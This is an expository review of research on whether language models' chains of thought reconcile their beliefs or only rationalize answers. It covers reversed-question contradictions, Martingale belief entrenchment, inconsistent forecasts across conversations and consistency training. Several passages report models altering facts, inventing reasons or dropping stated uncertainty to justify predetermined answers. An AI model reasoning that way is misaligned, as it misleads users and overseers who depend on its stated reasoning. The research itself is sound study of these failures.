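GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, with 13.49 per cent of its pairs flagged, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 6.54 per cent. Seven of the 15 models had rates below 0.5 per cent. The lowest was 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 1,024 tokens.

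Chance doesn't explain most of these cases. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected 100 responses per question from eight models with low rates, about 77 per cent of the flagged pairs still met the criteria. Ambiguity is a more serious concern. The original version of the study reported rates of 3.2 to 19.6 per cent, which fell sharply once the researchers filtered out ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, several times the share flagged for the best models. One of the pairs flagged for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64,000 tokens concerns the area of the city of Mérida, which is 27 square kilometres on Spanish Wikipedia and 59 on English Wikipedia.

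### Fewer contradictions with thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of self-contradiction fell from 1.84 per cent without thinking to 0.04 per cent with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, had a rate of 0.37 per cent, compared with 1.23 per cent for its ordinary model, V3. These differences don't fit the view that models use their chains of thought only to defend answers they have already settled on, because more thinking would then leave them contradicting themselves just as often.

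Besides altering facts, models sometimes flipped the answer, meaning they reasoned the same way about both questions but failed to reverse the final yes or no. A pair of questions can show both patterns.

| Model | Flagged pairs | Flagged pairs with altered facts | Flagged pairs with flipped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | 14.3% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 tokens | 0.04% | 100% | 0% |
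| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 tokens | 0.25% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% | 7.7% |

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered without thinking, nearly all of its flagged pairs involved flipped answers. In such a pair, the model may have a consistent view of which book is longer but write the wrong word at the end. Thinking removed most of these slips.

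Altered facts are better evidence of rationalization. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all pairs that involved altered facts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this was about 0.26 per cent without thinking, 0.04 per cent with 1,024 tokens and 0.19 per cent with 64,000. Altered facts were therefore almost as common with the largest budget as without thinking, though these percentages amount to only about 13, two and nine pairs. For DeepSeek, the share fell from 0.84 to 0.37 per cent, which fits the hopeful view better.

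The total number of pairs flagged for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from two to about a dozen when its token budget increased from 1,024 to 64,000. One reason is that the model declined to answer less often. At least one of its ten responses gave no definite answer for 27.1 per cent of questions with the smaller budget, compared with 6.5 per cent with the larger one. For about 80 per cent of the pairs flagged at 64,000 tokens, the model had sometimes given no definite answer at 1,024. Arcuschin and colleagues read responses for the original version of the study and found that the longer chains of thought sometimes ended in invented reasons for a yes or a no.

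They give an example involving two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered in 25 of 25 attempts that *Taal* came out later, and in 23 of another 25 that *Puratchikkaaran* did. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 throughout, but could not reliably date the other film. When the experimenters asked for that date directly, the model answered that it didn't know in all five attempts without extended thinking. With extended thinking, it gave dates from 1987 to 2013. The model mentioned its uncertainty about the dates in 32 per cent of its chains of thought on the comparison, but in none of its final answers.

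Even so, the rate at 64,000 tokens was well below the rate without thinking. Across all models, the length of a response was also almost uncorrelated (0.009) with whether its pair was flagged as contradictory. Within individual models, the correlation was positive in 12 of 16 cases and reached 0.31 for both Llama models, but a model may write more about questions that are harder for it.

### Whether the answer selects the facts

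Arcuschin and colleagues consider another explanation for the altered facts. Asking whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* may lead the model to recall a larger page count than asking the reverse. The model would then reason correctly from a wrong number, and the chain of thought would determine the answer. Its beliefs would still be inconsistent, but the cause would be fragmentation rather than rationalization.

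The researchers favour rationalization, partly because the models changed facts selectively. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept one book's length fixed and made the other book longer or shorter, whichever produced a yes. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model may have learned only one of the two values well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned the date of *Taal* but not that of *Puratchikkaaran*, so only the second date could easily vary with the wording.

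Switched arguments are harder to explain by recall, because the model can reach a different conclusion from the same facts. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 18 per cent of flagged pairs had switched arguments but no altered facts. A median of 52 per cent had only altered facts, and recall could in principle explain all of those.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3.3 70B leans towards yes or no before it begins to reason. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical predictor, to estimate from the model's internal activity at that point how often it would say yes to each type of question. At the best of the many locations they tried, the probe explained about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model said yes across types of question not used in training. The lean therefore exists before the chain of thought. But the probe predicts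 an average for each type of question, not the answer to a particular one, and wording that biases recall could produce the same result.

A better test would ask the model for both page counts first, then ask which book is longer. If the contradictions disappeared, the likely cause would be a failure to recall the page counts. If the model instead argued that its own page counts didn't settle the matter, the likely cause would be rationalization. The Ajay River case looks like rationalization, since the model could evidently state both latitudes.

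Mathematics offers cases where the facts are all in the question. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. They kept only the correct final answers, then looked for clearly illogical steps that helped the model reach the answer and that it never acknowledged as mistakes. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ the equation

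$$2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$$

has a solution in positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, found a solution for $n=1$. It tried one set of numbers for $n=2$, which didn't work, and announced after a supposedly careful examination that no larger $n$ works either. The conclusion is correct, but one failed attempt doesn't prove it.

The same model relied on this step when solving the problem but judged it obviously invalid when grading the solution in a new conversation.

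Thinking helped here as well. Such a step appeared in 18.84 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct answers without thinking and 4.39 per cent with it. The rate was 3.70 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 1.16 per cent for R1. The individual rates are rough because there were only 215 problems, and fewer correct answers, but a pair of Qwen models showed the same pattern.

### Belief changes that follow the first guess

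Contradictory answers can reveal rationalization only when a question has a counterpart that the model should answer differently. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs no such counterpart and also works on questions with no agreed answer. It tests for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for reasoning to push a belief further in the direction it already leaned.

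The measure relies on a property of Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 but expects to be at 0.8 after thinking it over. She already has reason to believe 0.8, so she should say 0.8 now. Her belief may still change, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction. If $b$ is her first belief and $\Delta b$ is the change that follows, then

$$E[\Delta b \mid b]=0$$

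for every value of $b$. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale.

To test for violations, He and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes in belief across many questions:

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a Bayesian reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones.

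Suppose a model moves from 0.7 to 0.8 on one question and from 0.3 to 0.2 on another. The changes are +0.1 and −0.1, and the first beliefs are 0.4 apart, so the slope is

$$\frac{0.1-(-0.1)}{0.7-0.3}=0.5.$$

If both beliefs had risen by 0.1, the slope would have been zero. Such a rise would also violate the martingale property, because its direction would be predictable, but it would be a general drift towards yes rather than entrenchment.

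He and colleagues tested models on forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and on contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. They also asked models to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The main experiments covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick.

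With a chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and kind of question had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. Each score measures a single reasoning step, so the effect can compound over several steps. If the score stayed at 0.103 and beliefs moved away from 0.5, a belief of 0.6 would reach about 0.77 after ten steps. At the forecasting average, it would reach about 0.64.

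Telling a model to consider that it might be wrong hardly helped. The average score, including experiments in which two copies of a model debated each other, was 0.072 with this instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. Telling the model to argue only for its existing belief raised the average to just 0.082. The three negative scores with a chain of thought all came from this last instruction, in paper review, which is strange if the score measures one-sided argument.

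Debate reduced entrenchment overall. None of the debate scores for forecasting differed reliably from zero, which fits Mercier and Sperber's idea that reasoning works better when arguments meet opposition. In paper review, though, debate often produced higher scores than a chain of thought did. GPT-4o with no special instruction scored 0.073 with a chain of thought and 0.189 with debate.

### Entrenchment or an underconfident first guess

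A positive slope shows that something is wrong, but the fault could lie in the first guess rather than the reasoning. A model that starts out too cautious should become more confident after it thinks. The earlier shifts in belief, from 0.7 to 0.8 and from 0.3 to 0.2, could be improvements, depending on how often the events happen.

The Brier score can measure this. It is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If 70 per cent of the events at 0.7 happen, the score before reasoning is

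$$0.7(1-0.7)^2+0.3(0-0.7)^2=0.21.$$

If 80 per cent happen, the first guess was underconfident, and the same reasoning makes the forecasts better instead of worse:

| How many events at 0.7 happen | Brier score at 0.7 | Brier score after moving to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The events at 0.3 give the same scores if 30 and 20 per cent of them happen, respectively. The Martingale Score is 0.5 in every case.

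The events' outcomes can distinguish between the two explanations. Let $k$ be the slope of a regression line that predicts outcomes from the model's first beliefs. If those beliefs are accurate, $k=1$. If 80 per cent of the events the model first put at 0.7 happen, and 20 per cent of those it put at 0.3, then $k=0.6/0.4=1.5$. Reasoning that ends in accurate probabilities should have a Martingale Score of $k-1$, which is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Only a score above $k-1$ shows that the reasoning pushed beliefs too far.

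He and colleagues report that belief changes leaned slightly towards the truth on average. This does not clearly favour the innocent explanation, because they measured the absolute difference between belief and outcome, which can fall when a model becomes overconfident. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a set of events, and 70 per cent of them happen. The average difference is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Moving each probability to 0.8 reduces it to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, although the Brier score gets worse.

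Their comparison of Martingale and Brier scores is better evidence of harmful entrenchment. In forecasting, combinations of model, prompt and method with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25. For forecasts with a chain of thought, a Martingale Score of 0 went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with one worse than 0.25. If the models had mostly been correcting underconfident guesses, Martingale Scores further from zero should not have gone with worse forecasts.

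This evidence isn't conclusive either. A model that knows little about the events may forecast badly and also become overconfident as it reasons, without the overconfidence causing the bad forecasts. He and colleagues controlled for the choice of model, prompt and method in some of their analyses, but these controls can't rule out every common cause. They also found no such relationship in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of quality. Comparing Brier scores before and after reasoning on the same questions would be a more direct test.

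It is also unclear whose beliefs the experiment measured. The series of probabilities came from a judge model, usually GPT-4o, which gave its own estimate before reading any of the chain of thought and again after each step. A judge that starts out cautious and becomes surer as it reads would produce a positive slope even if the belief of the model being judged never changed. Other judge models and two human evaluators mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, but they could agree on how convincing the reasoning was without knowing what the model believed at each step.

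Random error in the judge's readings has the opposite effect, pulling the slope down. If the judge happens to put a first belief 0.05 too high, the next reading will on average seem to show a fall of 0.05, so high first readings tend to come before falls. The scores were positive despite this, which means they could understate the real entrenchment.

Little of this evidence concerns reasoning models. R1 was the only one in the main experiments, and it was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other models. On r/ChangeMyView, with no special instruction, it scored 0.050 with a chain of thought, compared with 0.116 for V3. Its belief changes were also more likely to move towards the truth. However, because the scores are per step, a lower score over a longer chain of thought could add up to as much entrenchment. He and colleagues note that they did not systematically study models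 trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

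## The view that reasoning settles conflicts only within one conversation

On this view, reasoning can reconcile a model's beliefs in much the way the hopeful view describes, but only within one conversation. A model could reason fairly, resolve every conflict it finds and still contradict itself in a new conversation. Suppose it recalls both the street and the railroad, sees that its beliefs about them can't all be true, and concludes that both run northeast-southwest. If it is then asked in a new conversation only which way the railroad runs, it is as likely as ever to answer north-south, because its weights haven't changed and its new context doesn't include the earlier conclusion.

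### Why a conclusion stays where the model reached it

Lewis had to correct his beliefs only once, because he remembered the correction. A language model can compare only what is in its context, and making a correction there doesn't change its weights, so it has to make the same correction again in every conversation.

If the weights support two conflicting answers, then, separate conversations will agree only when each chain of thought reaches the same answer independently. Suppose there are two possible conclusions and the model reaches the right one with probability $r$ each time. Two conversations agree with probability

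$$r^2+(1-r)^2,$$

and ten conversations all reach the right conclusion with probability $r^{10}$.

| Chance of the right conclusion in one conversation | Two conversations agree | Ten conversations are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Reasoning that raised $r$ from 0.7 to 0.99 would remove most contradictions between conversations, even though no information passes between them. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests with reversed questions, a small thinking budget similarly removed nearly all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's self-contradictions.

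That result rules out the extreme version of the view, that reasoning never helps separate conversations agree. A more careful version predicts that separate conversations will agree when each chain of thought can calculate the answer or work it out from facts the model reliably knows, such as the release dates of two films. Contradictions would persist on matters of judgment, where one plausible argument leads to a probability of 35 per cent and another to 12 per cent.

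### The cost of checking every belief

A defender of this view can add that no reasoner could check all its beliefs against one another. Cherniak argued in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983) that philosophers usually presuppose an idealised memory. He proposed a more realistic model with separate stores, and argued that we can't judge whether people act rationally without considering the trade-offs in how they manage their memories. One of these trade-offs is compartmentalization, which is close to what Lewis called fragmentation. A language model's context is roughly like a small working memory, and its weights are roughly like a large long-term memory.

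In his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak put a number on the problem. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for a set of propositions. One proposition needs two rows, two need four, and $n$ independent propositions need $2^n$. To test a set of beliefs for consistency this way, a reasoner looks for a row that makes all of them true. For beliefs built from 138 independent propositions, the table has

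$$2^{138}\approx 3.5\times 10^{41}$$

rows. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and he let it run for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe. Light travels 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the width of a proton, in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and 20 billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The computer would therefore check

$$\frac{6.3\times10^{17}}{3.3\times10^{-24}}\approx 1.9\times10^{41}$$

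rows, a little over half the table. It would have finished a table for 137 propositions, but people have far more beliefs than that.

But a solver doesn't have to fill in the whole truth table. If one belief requires a proposition to be true, the solver can discard the half of the rows where it is false, and it can abandon a partial combination as soon as it breaks a rule. No known method is fast on every problem, but practical solvers often handle thousands of propositions because most real problems are far from the worst case. The solver in REFLEX worked on graphs with an average of more than 350 nodes, and a truth table for 350 propositions would have about 10¹⁰⁵ rows.

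A reasoner can also check only small groups of beliefs for consistency. Among 138 beliefs there are only 9,453 pairs. However, checking every pair would have missed Lewis's mistake, because any two of his three beliefs are compatible. Finding it requires checking beliefs three at a time, and 138 beliefs form 428,536 groups of three. If each comparison took a model 20 tokens, checking the pairs would take about 190,000 tokens and checking the groups of three about 8.6 million. The largest thinking budget that Arcuschin and colleagues used was 64,000 tokens.

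Most of those comparisons would be pointless, since a belief about a railroad has nothing to do with a belief about giraffes. If each of 138 yes/no variables depends directly on at most three others, a Bayesian network can describe all their probabilities with at most 138 × 2³ = 1,104 numbers, and any numbers between 0 and 1 will give a coherent set of probabilities. Someone who stored beliefs this way would never be open to a Dutch book. Language models aren't built this way, so they would have to search for the relevant connections.

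Cherniak's argument explains why a sensible reasoner would leave most of its beliefs unchecked, but not why it would fail to check two beliefs that obviously bear on each other. If a model gives an event a 35 per cent chance of happening and an 88 per cent chance of not happening, adding the two figures would expose the mistake.

### Forecasts in one conversation and in several

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave those two numbers when Filbry and colleagues asked it, in separate conversations, whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and whether it would not. The experimenters took their questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, or wrote close variants. They used ten sets of questions for each of the three rules illustrated earlier: normalization (an event and its opposite), monotonicity (broader and narrower events) and extensionality (two descriptions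 of the same event). For monotonicity, they used series of six thresholds, such as Russia controlling at least 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 or 95 per cent of Donbass.

The two reasoning models broke all three rules in separate conversations:

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan / does not | 35% / 88% | 15% / 80% |
| Russia controls at least 70% / at least 75% of Donbass | 60% / 80% | 70% / 80% |
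| Conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths / a death toll in four figures | 3% / 10% | 20% / 10% |

Qwen 2.5 32B, which answered without reasoning, did no better. It gave Nvidia's share price a 30 per cent chance of closing below $140 on at least one day in 2026 and a 60 per cent chance of closing below $130.

The violation rates fell sharply when the questions shared one conversation. They fell even for Qwen, which writes no chain of thought, so seeing earlier answers helps even without one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting, shared representation of their beliefs to apply them to.

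The experiment shows that reasoning isn't enough to close the gap between one conversation and several. Gemma reasoned before giving its contradictory answers, and so did Gemini, though at a low setting. The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning narrows the gap, because no model did this test with reasoning both on and off. The same researchers found that reasoning helped a great deal in the 20 Questions and ProteinWorld games, but in those games all the evidence was in one context.

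The violation rates probably exaggerate the inconsistency, because the test counts even the smallest deviation as a violation. The experimenters also set the models to choose their tokens partly at random. Suppose a model is equally likely to put an event at 0.60 or 0.65, and its opposite at 0.40 or 0.35. The two numbers add up to 1 only half the time, so random variation of five points could produce a violation rate of 50 per cent. Gemini's answers about Taiwan are off by 23 points, but Filbry and colleagues don't report the average size of the violations.

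At least one of the test's pairs isn't equivalent, either. One question is whether federal courts will "block" certain restrictions on postal ballots, and the other is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking should be at least as likely. Qwen gave 70 per cent for blocking and 60 for striking down, which is sensible but counts as a violation in the test. Gemini and Gemma both gave the higher probability to striking down, so their answers were inconsistent even on the more careful reading.

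The good results within one conversation need similar caution, because a model can pass the test just by making its second number fit its first. In separate conversations, Gemini put the probability of a blockade of Taiwan at 35 per cent and of no blockade at 88 per cent. If it had answered both questions in one conversation, it could have put a blockade at 35 per cent and then no blockade at 65. With the order reversed, it could have put no blockade at 88 per cent and then a blockade at 12. Both conversations would pass the test, yet the probability of a blockade would be almost three times as high in the first as in the second. Asking the questions in both orders would show whether this happens.

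### How far a belief depends on one chain of thought

If a conclusion reached by reasoning holds only within one conversation, two chains of thought about the same question should leave the model with somewhat different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder tested this in September 2026 with the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate chains of thought about each case. One task was to reason about how likely a player in the party game Werewolf was to be the werewolf, without having to settle on a number. The experimenters then asked for a probability five times after each chain of thought. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per model in each of three settings.

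To separate the effect of the opening from other random variation, they calculated an intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between openings and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among answers that share an opening. If the choice of opening made no difference, the ICC would be zero. If it completely determined the answer, the ICC would be one. The values were typically around 0.5.

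Suppose both kinds of variation have a standard deviation of seven percentage points. Two answers that follow the same opening will then typically differ by about

$$\sqrt{2\times 7^2}\approx 10$$

points, and two that follow different openings by about

$$\sqrt{2\times(7^2+7^2)}=14$$

points. Starting again with new reasoning therefore makes the model's answers differ about 40 per cent more than asking it again after the same reasoning.

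An opening also affects more than the number the model gives. After each opening, Smolin and Wilder asked all 16 of their questions about beliefs and decisions, then used the answers to some to predict the answers to others. Predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers followed the same opening, but answers that followed a different opening usually still had some predictive value. The weights give every conversation a common starting point, and the chain of thought moves the belief from there in a direction that depends partly on chance.

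This fits the view that a reasoned belief belongs to one conversation, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes separate conversations less consistent. The ICC measures only a share of the variation, and even half of the variation is harmless if the total is very small. Smolin and Wilder didn't measure how much the answers would have varied without the openings. The models also had only to judge a case, with no conflict to resolve.

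### Choices that the model never writes down

A model may not keep a belief even within a single conversation if the belief isn't in the text. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or one of ten entities, then answer yes/no questions from another model trying to guess it. After each turn, the researchers asked the model which target it had chosen, using a separate copy of the conversation so that nothing was added to the main one.

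All the models changed their targets, and most did so at least once in every game. GPT-4o named a different target after 43 per cent of turns in the number game and 23 per cent in the entity game. For the other models, which had versions with and without reasoning, the share of turns with a change was:

| Model | Numbers, no reasoning | Numbers, reasoning | Entities, no reasoning | Entities, reasoning |
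|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

Reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others. Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overthink the simple number game, although Claude shows the opposite pattern. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the researchers turned off random sampling for the models without reasoning but couldn't for every reasoning version.

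Another possible explanation is that the model never chose a target. If its context contains no target, asking for one may prompt the model to pick one that fits the answers so far. The model could state a target in its chain of thought on the first turn, but many chat systems drop the chain of thought from the context once the model has answered. Putting the chosen target into the context kept the models from drifting.

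In most of these games, reasoning reduced the contradictions that a player could see. DeepSeek's answers contradicted each other in 81 per cent of its number games without reasoning and 29 per cent with it, even though its hidden target changed more often with reasoning. A reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.1 also judged these contradictions, so the figures may be somewhat off. Still, someone who read only the conversation would have thought that reasoning had made the model's beliefs more stable.

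In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between a model's beliefs and the logic of what it writes. They tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows, because a chain of thought can be read as a record of changing beliefs only if they do. Every option in their multiple-choice questions is correct, so a model can't do better just by being good at the task. Increasing model size alone didn't improve consistency, but further training on text about code and mathematics did. The models with this training also made more logical errors, so belief consistency and logical consistency don't necessarily improve together.

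### Carrying a conclusion into later conversations

The simplest way for developers to preserve a model's conclusions after a conversation ends is to record them and put them in the context of later conversations. Filbry and colleagues similarly recommend that AI systems that do science keep an explicit record of their beliefs. Such a record would have prevented the contradiction about Taiwan if the system had looked up the right entry. But thousands of conclusions won't all fit in the context, and a question about the street may not retrieve the entry about the railroad. The first step of reconciliation, bringing up the conflicting belief, then becomes a search problem.

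Developers can also train the model on its conclusions, which changes the weights and therefore affects every later conversation. Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues proposed an early method in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024). It has four steps:

1. Start with some seed statements, either from a trusted source or from the model itself.
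2. Prompt the model to write further statements that follow from the seeds or contradict them.
3. Estimate how likely the model thinks each statement is to be true, then find the most probable set of true and false labels that contains no contradiction.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

The third step resembles REFLEX's solver. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the street running northeast-southwest and 0.6 to its running east-west. Treating the two judgments as independent, the labels have these scores:

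| Label true | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but contradictory |
| Northeast-southwest only | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| East-west only | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

The method rules out the first row and picks the second. If the model has also written that the railroad must run northeast-southwest because it is parallel to the street, training can include that statement too. The model should then give the revised answer in a later conversation about the railroad alone, without any reasoning.

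Unlike REFLEX, which repairs beliefs outside the model, this method changes the model itself. Akyürek and colleagues reported that it improved accuracy at judging claims by 12 per cent on one dataset, even when all the seeds came from the model. This directly answers the claim that reasoning can't affect other conversations. However, the training covers only the consequences the model writes out. After fine-tuning, Shi's models could recite a person's new citizenship and still name the old country's head of state, so changing one answer doesn't guarantee that related answers will change too. The method also depends on the model's confidence. If the model had given 0.8 to the wrong direction, training would have spread the mistake to the railroad.

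### Training a model to be steady

Other methods train for consistency directly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, keeping each answer in the context. Before each new answer, they measured the model's probabilities for the options. On average, these drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A coherent forecaster's average belief shouldn't drift predictably (see the discussion of martingales), so the early drift is a form of inconsistency.

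Kim and colleagues then trained the models to start with the probabilities they would otherwise have reached later. Let $p^{(k)}$ be the model's probabilities for its $k$th answer from now, averaged over the answers it might give in between. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=E_{k_1<k_2}\!\left[H\!\left(p^{(k_2)},\,p^{(k_1)}\right)\right],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure that is smallest when the second distribution matches the first. The procedure holds the later distribution, $p^{(k_2)}$, fixed, so only the earlier one moves. If a model first gives an option a probability of 0.5 and would reach 0.7 after a few answers, training pulls the first number towards 0.7. In practice, the experimenters looked at most six answers ahead.

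The training greatly reduced drift in both models. It used questions from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, but drift also fell on two other benchmarks. This shows that training can move a belief that develops within a conversation into the weights.

The belief the model settles on isn't necessarily better than its first one. Llama got 78 per cent of CommonsenseQA questions right when it answered in the ordinary way. When it answered each question repeatedly without training, only 50 per cent of the answers it settled on were right. Kim and colleagues could restore the accuracy by first putting a few of the model's ordinary answers into the prompt, and the trained model scored 77 or 78 per cent with such answers in its prompt. They acknowledge that their method stabilises false beliefs as well as true ones. The method also works on repeated answers to one question, so it wouldn't detect a conflict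 between beliefs about the street and the railroad.

Luo and colleagues found a different gap, between the model's hidden target and its visible answers, when they trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its secret number. Training that penalised any change from its initial probabilities cut the share of turns with a new target from 37 to 14 per cent, but the model's visible answers still contradicted each other in every game. Training it to name the right target when asked reduced the visible contradictions to 14 per cent of games, but the hidden target still changed after 32 per cent of turns.

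### Consistent verdicts that aren't better ones

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tested whether rewarding good arguments makes a model's beliefs about moral questions both consistent and sound (*Consistency Is Not Validity*). They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both duties in each dilemma. They then trained a small version of Gemma 4, with about 4 billion effective parameters, to argue each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism.

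For each prompt, the model reasoned and wrote eight arguments. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, making 56 judgments, and training rewarded the arguments that won. The reward depended on argument quality, and no one told the model which verdict was right. Training acted directly only on the visible answers, not the chain of thought.

The model was then less likely to change its verdict when the experimenters reversed the order of the options in an ambiguous dilemma. Other measures didn't improve:

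| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

"Framing" in the third row means the premises built into a user's request for advice, which may be false or one-sided. The second row measures another contradiction between conversations. When two people quarrel and each describes the quarrel to the model, the model often tells both that they are right. Training on arguments barely changed this.

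The trained model scored its own answers for acceptance of the user's framing, but acceptance also rose, by 4.3 percentage points, when a larger version of Gemma 4 did the scoring. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for firm verdicts learns to base them on the premises that are easiest to use, which are those in the prompt. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

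Applying the training to the chain of thought as well didn't fix the problem. That version wrote longer chains of thought on the advice questions and accepted the user's framing 5.8 percentage points more often than the first trained version. It recovered some of the lost accuracy on fables but was still less accurate on them than the original model.

Putting four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt steadied its verdicts more than changing the weights did. Reversing the options then changed only 2.1 per cent of the verdicts, but the model's acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0 per cent.

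Each version of the training ran only once on one small model, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The improvement in consistency also didn't extend to every task. When the trained model judged pairs of human-written arguments, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5 per cent of cases, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

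## Whether the written reasoning decides the answer

If reasoning reconciles beliefs, the answer should depend on what the model writes. The model should switch from its initial answer when its chain of thought reveals a conflict, and editing the text should be able to change the answer. If the reasoning is post-hoc rationalization, the model should settle on an answer before it has written much, and editing the text should not change it. These tests can't distinguish the hopeful view from the view that reasoning reconciles beliefs only within one conversation, because each test runs within a single conversation.

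### Reflections that confirm and reflections that correct

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep writing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (October 2025) measured the effect of this extra text. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, which had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Another language model read each chain of thought and marked every line that gave a candidate answer, meaning a value for what the problem asked for. This model only had to recognise answers, not solve the problems. Human checkers reviewed 426 of the marks and judged 94 per cent of them correct.

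Kang and colleagues use "reflection" to mean the text between one candidate answer and the next. A reflection is confirming if it keeps a right answer or repeats the same wrong one, and correcting if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. The rest replace a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with another.

More than 90 per cent of reflections were confirming, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent were correcting. Reflections took up between 17 and 48 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. That gain is a net figure:

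$$\text{final accuracy}-\text{first accuracy}=\text{share corrected}-\text{share spoiled},$$

where both shares compare a solution's first candidate with its final answer. A gain of two points could mean that the model corrected 2 per cent of its solutions and spoiled none, or that it corrected 5 per cent and spoiled 3.

Reflection can only repair wrong first answers, so the share of them it repairs is a fairer measure of its value than these figures, which make it look almost useless. Qwen3-8B's accuracy averaged 84.7 per cent with its full reasoning and 80.9 per cent when the experimenters stopped it at its first candidate answer. The full reasoning therefore lowered its error rate from 19.1 to 15.3 per cent, a net repair of about one wrong answer in five. The true figure may be lower, because the program that stopped the model could have treated an intermediate result as an answer.

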